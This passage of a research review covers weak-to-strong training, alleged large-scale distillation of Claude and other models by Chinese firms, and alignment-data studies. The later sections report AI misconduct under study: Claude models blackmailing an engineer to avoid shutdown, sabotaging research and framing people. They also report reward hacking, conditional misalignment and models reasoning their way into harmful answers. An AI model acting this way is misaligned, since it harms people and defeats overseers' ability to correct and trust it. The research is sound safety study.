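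Supervision can also be weak because the rewards are poor. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision.

Trained on only eight mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off at about 300 updates. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10.8 points before its reward levelled off at 55 updates. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so Qwen was probably learning to apply its existing knowledge more reliably.

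In the next test, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the wrong answer the model itself gave most often. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama's results got worse when 50% or more were replaced. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong answers, which suggests it could fit a wrong answer about as easily as a right one. Qwen seems to have been protected because the errors were harder for it to fit, as with the large students in the OpenAI study.

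Finally, they removed the correct answers and rewarded the student for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Rewarding a model for confidence eventually ruined its performance in every case.

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain Llama's failures. The models differed in whether their written steps supported the final answer, which another language model judged. In mathematics, Llama more often reached a correct answer through steps that didn't justify it, which Rahman and colleagues take as a sign of memorizing.

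### Learning what changed in a weak teacher

On-policy distillation trains a student to match its teacher's probabilities, so a weak teacher's limits would seem hard to avoid. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50% after training with grades from JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3%.

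Direct-OPD instead uses two versions of the weak teacher, from before and after its reinforcement learning. It grades each token by the logarithm of the later version's probability minus the logarithm of the earlier version's. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for a token from 0.02 to 0.10, and the student already gives it 0.30. Ordinary on-policy distillation grades the token at ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10, and makes it less likely. Direct-OPD grades it at ln(0.10/0.02), or +1.61, and makes it more likely. The student learns from the change in the teacher's probabilities rather than from their final values. A penalty keeps the student from moving too far from its starting point.

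With this method, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, although both started above the teacher. The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 processors. In a related experiment, training the small teacher with reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 processors, half the time the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed. The grades become less reliable late in long answers, and the best penalty strength differs between teacher-student pairs.

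Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the same change in the teacher more cautiously. Their student does its own reinforcement learning, with a program that checks its answers, and they use the teacher only to rescale part of each update. If an update has a component of 3 along the teacher's direction of change and 4 at right angles to it, the method raises the 3 to 4.5 and leaves the 4 unchanged. The method also enlarges components that point against the teacher's direction, so the student can move away from the teacher faster when the checker supports it. They introduce this part gradually because early attempts are less reliable.

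In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter student that combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.9% over five points in training, compared with 39.4% for either method alone. The student trained only by distillation levelled off near the teacher's score of 38.7%. These students were larger than their teachers but started well below them, at 26.0% here, so they were stronger only in potential.

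The two papers' results for Direct-OPD conflict. Park and colleagues tested it on one mathematics competition and two kinds of puzzle, where it averaged 37.8%, compared with 45.4% for reinforcement learning alone. They used the original paper's settings, but Feng and colleagues warn that the best settings vary, so poor tuning may explain some of the shortfall. The students' weak starting performance may also matter, because their text could be unlike any on which the teacher's reinforcement learning had an effect.

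Both methods ultimately depend on reliable checking. The student in Direct-OPD needs no checker, but its teacher learned from one. Both methods therefore reuse training that takes little compute, but they don't solve the problem that motivated the OpenAI study, where nobody can tell whether the strong model's answer is right.

### When the target is better than the student

Charikar and colleagues also ran their simulations with the better model supervising the worse one. The student's disagreement with its supervisor now measured how much accuracy the student had lost. In the essay example, suppose two different essays deserve grades of 3 and 7, the teacher grades both correctly, and the student can't tell them apart. The student again gives both a 5, and its misfit is again 4, but this time all of it is error. The theorem doesn't apply because the student can no longer learn the correct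 grading.

A student may fail to fit a target because the target is wrong or because it is too hard for the student to learn. A developer can't tell which from the training loss alone, and the confidence loss would push the student towards its own answer in both cases. Nor does the student's larger size show that the target is wrong. When Charikar and colleagues pretrained both networks on very little data, the smaller one learned better features, and the larger one lost accuracy by disagreeing with it.

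Most weak-to-strong experiments also use a single label or chess move as the target. Such a target has no tone, layout or reasoning for the student to copy in place of the skill, so these experiments can't show when imitation of a long answer becomes shallow. Park and colleagues come closer by comparing writing style across 101 features, such as punctuation and connecting words. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's style was closer to the weak teacher's than to the style of a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. With their own method, it was closer to the style of the reinforcement-learning student. A student can therefore pick up a weak teacher's style along with its limits, but it can avoid both if the teacher only adjusts the student's own updates.

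The most direct evidence about better targets comes from Rahman and colleagues, who tried to repair Llama's failures. They trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Some copies had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All then went through reinforcement learning with only eight problems, with majority-vote rewards, or with 70% of the answers wrong. The copies trained on final solutions learned little from eight problems or majority votes, even with the extra mathematical text. Those trained on traces improved in both cases, and with the extra text they also coped with the wrong answers. The steps in their answers also supported their conclusions more often.

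## What released models show about large-scale copying

Researchers in the controlled studies knew what each student had trained on. Several companies are now accused of copying rivals' models on a far larger scale, and outsiders can test the resulting models. If these models had learned only a rival's tone and layout, they should do badly on unfamiliar problems. But their developers also pretrained them on vast amounts of text and used reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know how much each kind of training contributed.

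### The allegations

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. Based on the scale and sophistication of the collection, the agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development work. They believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

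The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3, and that StepFun used outputs from Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding.

The agencies list 12 American models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the release dates don't all fit this account. At least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

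Anthropic has published counts of the requests it attributes to each company. The figures for the first three companies below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The smaller Alibaba figure comes from a complaint to US senators, reported in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The larger one comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

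| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills or outputs sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | – |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Written reasoning |

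The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. An agent may also need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, so an exchange is not the same as a training example.

OpenAI has also raised the issue in a letter to a House committee, and Google has done so in a threat report on distillation. Toner (2026) cites both in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a wide scale.

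### The replies

China rejected the agencies' claims the next day (Associated Press, 2026). Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not publicly responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

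At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November. Distillation is legal and common, and Anthropic describes it as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. The dispute is about collecting outputs through fraudulent accounts and against the provider's terms.

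### Main reason or one factor among several

The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation could be both the largest factor and one of several, so the two sides disagree about how much it contributed, and neither gave a number.

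The amount of data doesn't settle this. Billions of tokens is a tiny fraction of a large model's pretraining data, but DeepSeek's small R1 students improved greatly after training on only about four billion. The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't track success very well either. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many as DeepSeek, yet TechInformed reports that both companies, along with Moonshot, had models in the top 15 of a performance ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models, whose traffic Anthropic can't see.

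Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe the copying openly. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. These cases confirm that the practice exists and that some of it involves careful selection, but they don't show how much it contributed to any flagship model.

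The size of the remaining gap is also hard to interpret. In a technical report quoted by Lawfare, DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the best models. A lag of a few months could result from copying each new American release or from working independently with fewer chips.

### Outputs used for more than copying

Some of the alleged uses differ from the SFT that Gudibande and colleagues tested in 2023. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a rubric. In that case the student generates its own answers and is not trained on Claude's wording. According to Song and Zheng, a teacher whose probabilities are hidden can still score answers or choose between them, which makes a form of on-policy distillation possible. Anthropic also says that companies use its models to generate tens of thousands of tasks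 for reinforcement learning. A model trained on those tasks could benefit greatly from Claude without copying any of its solutions.

Another alleged method resembles DAgger, in which the teacher responds to situations the student has reached. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some companies sent Claude conversations that their own models had had with users. Claude's replies would show how a stronger model responds after a weaker model's messages, including its mistakes.

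Other requests were meant to recover reasoning that Claude doesn't normally show. DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. That text could still be useful, but Claude already knew the answer when writing it, so it may have the same weakness as expert solutions.

A strong score from one of these models could therefore come from copied text, from Claude's grades, from practice on tasks Claude wrote, or from something else.

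### Testing the finished models

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes an independent comparison led by the US standards agency. It tested R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, and narrower in question answering and some knowledge tests.

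Unlike the ChatGPT imitators of 2023, DeepSeek's models don't seem especially weak on facts, probably because DeepSeek pretrained a very large model on web text, whereas the imitators started from much smaller ones. The DeepSeek models' weakness in software engineering could equally mean that skill at long tasks is harder to copy than skill at answering questions, or that DeepSeek had done less reinforcement learning on such tasks. The researchers called their findings preliminary, and all three models date from 2025, before most of the collection that Anthropic has counted.

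Tests written after a model's release can rule out that it memorised the questions, but they can't show where a skill came from. Suppose two models each solve 60% of a new set of olympiad problems, one trained on Claude's solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The test shows that neither model is merely imitating the look of a proof, but it gives no reason to think that copying was necessary.

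Kimi-K3 leads the Qwen and GLM teachers on CL-bench, which tests how well models apply rules from long documents. Copying tone and layout alone could hardly produce that lead. If Kimi-K3 did train on Claude Fable 5's outputs, the result is evidence that such training can be part of a recipe that produces real skill, but again it doesn't separate the effect of those outputs from that of Moonshot's pretraining and reinforcement learning.

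Comparing how models carry out tasks might reveal more than comparing their scores. In the study of terminal agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 did not share Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to skip checks. However, it was released before Opus 4.6, so it could only have learned from earlier Claude models, which may have checked more often.

National comparisons are also becoming less clear. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Part of an American product's score may therefore come from a Chinese developer's training, and perhaps indirectly from another American company's outputs.

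### What developers disclose about their training

Published training recipes give some idea of what developers think copied text can do. In *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and GLM-5 from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as combining SFT, distillation, and reinforcement learning with rewards for correct results. They say all three recipes include on-policy distillation. All three companies are among the seven that Anthropic accused in September, according to ClawBeat.

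These developers added stages in which the student writes its own answers, which suggests that copying text didn't give them everything they wanted. The Qwen3 team's results support this, since both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation improved the model a good deal after SFT. But these choices don't prove that copying had reached its limit, because other studies found that well-tuned SFT can come close to on-policy distillation.

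The usual form of on-policy distillation also limits the choice of teacher, because it needs the teacher's token probabilities and customers of a commercial chatbot normally receive only text. A developer would therefore use one of its own models or an open-weight model at this stage. A rival chatbot's outputs could still influence the student indirectly if the teacher had learned from them earlier.

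Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher's own text can still help during on-policy distillation if the developer selects it carefully. Their student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, and their teacher was JustRL-1.5B. In ordinary training, the student made two attempts at each problem and the teacher graded both. The researchers replaced one attempt with a solution written by the teacher. They chose a correct solution if there was one, and if there were several, the one that best matched the student's likely tokens.

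With only one teacher solution to choose from, the student's average on AIME 2025 fell from 26.7% to 25.8%. With four, it rose to 29.2%. It reached 30.0% when the teacher wrote two solutions and, if both were wrong, could try again after seeing the correct answer. The gain from 26.7% to 30.0% equals one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence for combining copied text with grades rather than using either alone.

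Recipes like these describe the stages of training, but not how much each stage contributed or who wrote the SFT text. Even the developer may not fully know, because web pages used for pretraining can contain outputs from a rival's model, as DeepSeek found.

### Why these models can't reveal a threshold

Testing released models cannot establish the distance at which imitation becomes shallow. To measure how far the targets were from the student's own outputs, researchers would need the copied outputs and the student as it was just before it trained on them. To measure the effect of copying, they would need a second copy of that student with the same later training but without the copied outputs. Developers could make this comparison, but they would have to repeat it with nearer and more distant targets to find where imitation becomes shallow.

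Cutting off the supply of outputs might roughly indicate how much developers depend on them. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have reduced the data collected from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves. If Chinese models now fall further behind, that would suggest they needed a steady supply of new outputs. It wouldn't show that what they had already learned was shallow, because a model keeps its skills when its developer loses access to the teacher.

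Even a large cut may leave enough data to be useful. A reduction of 90 to 99 percent would leave between 1.5 and 15 million of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, and some of the students described earlier improved greatly with about a thousand reasoning traces.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that American companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. The experiments with altered traces suggest that scattered wrong answers would do little harm to a student model, and that removing or reordering reasoning steps would do more. The Next Web points out that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

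Any slowdown would be hard to attribute to these defences alone. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, Washington said in November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, which developers need for pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

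## What this means for alignment data

Developers also use training targets to give a model good values and conduct, but the model may learn only the wording here too. A real disposition to behave well should carry over to situations unlike the training examples and survive later training. Some early safety training fell well short of this because it mainly changed how a model's answers begin.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with the pretrained models they came from. Using harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, it measured the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and the pretrained model's at each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would.

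Opening with a refusal is enough to make a model look safe. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore succeed by changing the first few tokens, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

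Qi and colleagues blame a gap in the training targets. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. Under reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never produces a partial harmful answer that the reward could penalise. Their remedy, like DAgger, teaches the model to recover from a bad position. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They mixed these with the model's own answers to ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour.

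When an answer already contained ten harmful tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 51.5% of the time. After this training, the model did so 2.9% of the time, and its win rate on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The new targets were very distant from the model's own outputs because they were incoherent text that neither a person nor the model would normally write. They helped because they covered a situation missing from the earlier data. *SAVeR²* (2026), a later method that trains models to apply their reasoning to safety, also changed predictions throughout the answer. The reported KL divergence from the original model was high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts. This measurement shows where the predictions changed, but not whether the model's judgment improved.

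### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) deals with a harder kind of good conduct than refusing a request. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own with tools. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct averaged 22% across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

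The researchers first tried training on examples of correct behaviour. They had Claude respond to thousands of invented dilemmas similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the unethical option. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then gave Claude an instruction while it wrote its responses and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting responses lowered the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

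Claude takes the right action in both datasets, but the responses differ in how much space they give to the reasons for it. In one response written without the instruction, Claude mostly weighs the goals of its ship-inspection job before declining to sabotage a rival system. In a response written with the instruction, it explains why changing performance data would be falsification and plans to object through proper channels. The reasons appear in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off separate reasoning traces.

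The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the tests, because in it a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why operations staff and company leaders should be involved, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the misconduct rate to about 1%. The researchers needed about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas to do as well.

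The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in them but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These results are good evidence that the model trained on advice learned something more general than the right answer to the test.

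The benefit depended heavily on the final step in preparing the data. In this step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of Claude's intended values and character, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, even though Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution when writing the first drafts. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error.

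### Whether the author or the content mattered

These answers were off-policy because Claude would rarely have written them by default. But the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, both wrote the advice and learned from it. The instructions and the rewrite changed which considerations appeared in the answers, but not the knowledge or capacity behind them. Similarly, the pirate answers in the off-model experiments came from a familiar source, even though their wording was unfamiliar.

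The plain transcripts of correct behaviour were closer to Claude's usual outputs and helped least. Claude already behaved well in 78% of the test cases, so filtering its responses for good behaviour mostly trained it on what it already did. Another result also suggests that some distance helps. A well-behaved answer is more surprising after a prompt that tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and Kutasov and colleagues report, without giving figures, that training on such pairs reduced misconduct further.

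None of these comparisons changes the author while keeping the content the same. A full test would need four datasets, with plain and well-reasoned examples from Claude and the same two kinds from another model. Kutasov and colleagues compared only the two from Claude. Their results show that content matters a great deal when the author stays the same, but they don't show whether the same reasons would work as well in the words of another model or a person.

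### Misconduct that appears only in some contexts

The closest test of whether it matters who wrote the training data involves bad behavior. Researchers had already found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied several ways of preventing this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When they asked it to write its answers inside a Python template, the figure was 25%.

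The helpful chats had trained the model to behave well in chats, but the template resembled the insecure code in its training data. Even when insecure code made up only 20% of that data, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions asked in the template. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, and a test that doesn't resemble the bad training data can miss it completely.

The experiment on authorship used inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model might treat the behaviour as a response to the instruction and not as part of its character. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer the same 6,000 trivia questions with obvious lies, then trained each model on its own lies or on the other's.

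When the researchers later put the instruction back and asked unrelated questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own text gave none when the instruction was only similar, such as one to give "obvious answers". But in a second comparison, training on the model's own text helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot and did not help Qwen3-32B. The researchers also trained DeepSeek and Qwen on five datasets that ranged from familiar to surprising, and the more surprising datasets led to more conditional misalignment.

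A developer can also change the content of the training data while still using text written by another model. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek on lies that Qwen had written after reasoning about the instruction. Under the original instruction, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when the training data included the reasoning, 6.3% when the reasoning was removed, and 18.4% when Qwen had written the lies without reasoning. The reasoning traces may have helped because they give an innocent explanation for the lies, such as that the user wants to play a game.

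Authorship and content therefore both had some effect, but this is indirect evidence about how to teach good conduct. The self-written answers were not fully on-policy, because the models wrote them before training. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the researchers also discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the data would differ from the model's usual outputs.

### Training on documents about good conduct

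Developers can also teach values by training the model on documents about them between pretraining and training on conversations, a stage they call midtraining. The documents may be invented articles, podcast transcripts or stories about how an AI should behave. They contain few or no example conversations, so their form is close to that of the pretraining data and far from that of the model's eventual answers.

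Kutasov and colleagues turned sets of such documents into chats by having Claude write a question that each document would answer. The chats contained almost the same facts, but models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model is used to learning facts from documents. A chat in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact may also teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic. This fits the earlier finding that models trained to answer questions about unknown facts became less accurate. Documents had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values, which test behaviour more than recall.

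Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character described in their training data.

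Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that training a model on documents about its specification, or spec, which describes how its developer wants it to behave, can change what it learns from later examples. They wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by the cheeses' affordability and the other by their American origin. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

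The method also worked on tests like Anthropic's, in which an AI agent learns that its company may replace it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model took a harmful action. The example conversations here were simple chats without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with reasoning, no documents | 48 | 14 |
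| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5 | 7 |

Documents also reduced the number of example conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero without any documents.

Li and colleagues then compared a spec that only stated its rules with one that also explained the values behind them. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 misread its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. This fell to 2% when the spec explained the values, and to 12% when it added more detailed rules instead.

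A value's written description is a poor guide to what else will change when a model is trained on it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how closely they then followed 65 others. The effect of one value on another had a correlation of only 0.05 with the similarity of their written descriptions, but 0.45 with the similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied them. Models trained on a dataset meant to teach one value should therefore be tested on others, including ones that seem unrelated.

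### Saying one thing and doing another

Other experiments with documents had much weaker results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair allocation or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model with about 110 billion parameters read 190 million tokens about the charter, then trained on 8,192 assignments for which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

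The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the assignments changed to give the job to the cheapest crew, in violation of the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers to questions about the rules were still correct, and they favored the rules over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

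The documents also worked poorly for rules that the later examples never used. The model followed two such rules only 53% of the time, though that was more than the 19% without the documents. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar split between what a model says and how it learns. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that described reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) as a useful way for developers to find faults. After 200 million tokens, the model expressed this view even when challenged. They then rewarded it for cheating on programming problems. If it really saw such cheating as harmless, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave elsewhere, but it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had not been trained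 on the documents. Putting the same message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misconduct in the original model.

In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did steer the model, which adopted those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an old one. Pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad character but not to associate cheese with a political view, which may explain why Li and colleagues' method worked so well.

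In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of scenarios in which an AI behaves well, and a second copy on scenarios in which an AI behaves badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to these scenarios. After training in reasoning, they did about equally well on most realistic chat tests and, on average, on tests of agents. On some tests, both did better than a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of scenario may have made the issue more prominent.

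OpenAI's result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI's documents described scenarios, while Anthropic's also covered a detailed constitution. OpenAI also deliberately left out the safety training that normally follows. Documents may be most useful when later examples show the model how to act on them.

### Character training against opposing rewards

In the study by Baines and colleagues, the model had learned its charter mostly from documents. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model more extensive training in three stages. They trained it first on documents about a constitution, then on answers it had written when given the constitution, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded it for following the constitution. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

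One experiment rewarded harmful answers to requests in a particular format. The original model's rate of harmful answers in that format rose from 8% to 82% after 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% by then and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. When the judge continued to reward following the constitution on other prompts, the character-trained models still reached 65%. The rule against causing harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, since a model trained without that rule learned just as slowly.

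Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the model wrote that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The training had taught the models to consult their principles, but when rewards favored answers that conflicted with those principles, the models often used the principles to justify the rewarded answer.

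Some good conduct survived outside the rewarded task. After training on programming environments that rewarded cheating, the character-trained models cheated on programming problems, but on written tasks with flawed grading they still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training in harmful answers, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more. Earlier studies may have found character training durable because the rewards in their later training did not directly oppose it.

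Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions with and without reasons for their rules and found little difference. This is weak evidence against explaining values. One version justified the rule against harm by appealing to America's interest in leading AI, and there are better arguments for that rule. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution.

One theory of why good conduct fades concerns how varied it is. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the effect of later SFT into the influence of the new data and a pull away from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, where good and bad answers never begin with the same token, the pull at the first token is

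$$-a\sum_i g_i^2+(1-a)\sum_i b_i^2$$

Here *a* is the model's chance of giving a good answer, *g_i* is the probability that a good answer opens with token *i*, and *b_i* is the same probability for a bad answer. If the result is negative, the model shifts towards bad answers unless the new data counteract this.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and its bad answers are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If every good answer opens with the same token, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the good answers are also spread evenly over ten openings, the pull is −0.09 + 0.01, or −0.08, about a tenth as strong. It is weaker because SFT pushes likely tokens down hardest, and each good opening is now less likely. A model that nearly always refuses with "I cannot" should therefore lose that behaviour more easily than a model whose good answers open in many different ways.

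The theory also predicts that a model will relearn good behavior faster than it first learned it, and the researchers' experiments confirmed this. A drop in good behavior after later training may therefore be partly shallow, like some of the math losses after off-model SFT.

Limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model's opening tokens can preserve its safety training, though it doesn't make that training any deeper. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty that mainly limited changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

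### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Text can also pass on a trait that it never mentions, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A related student model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect is reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

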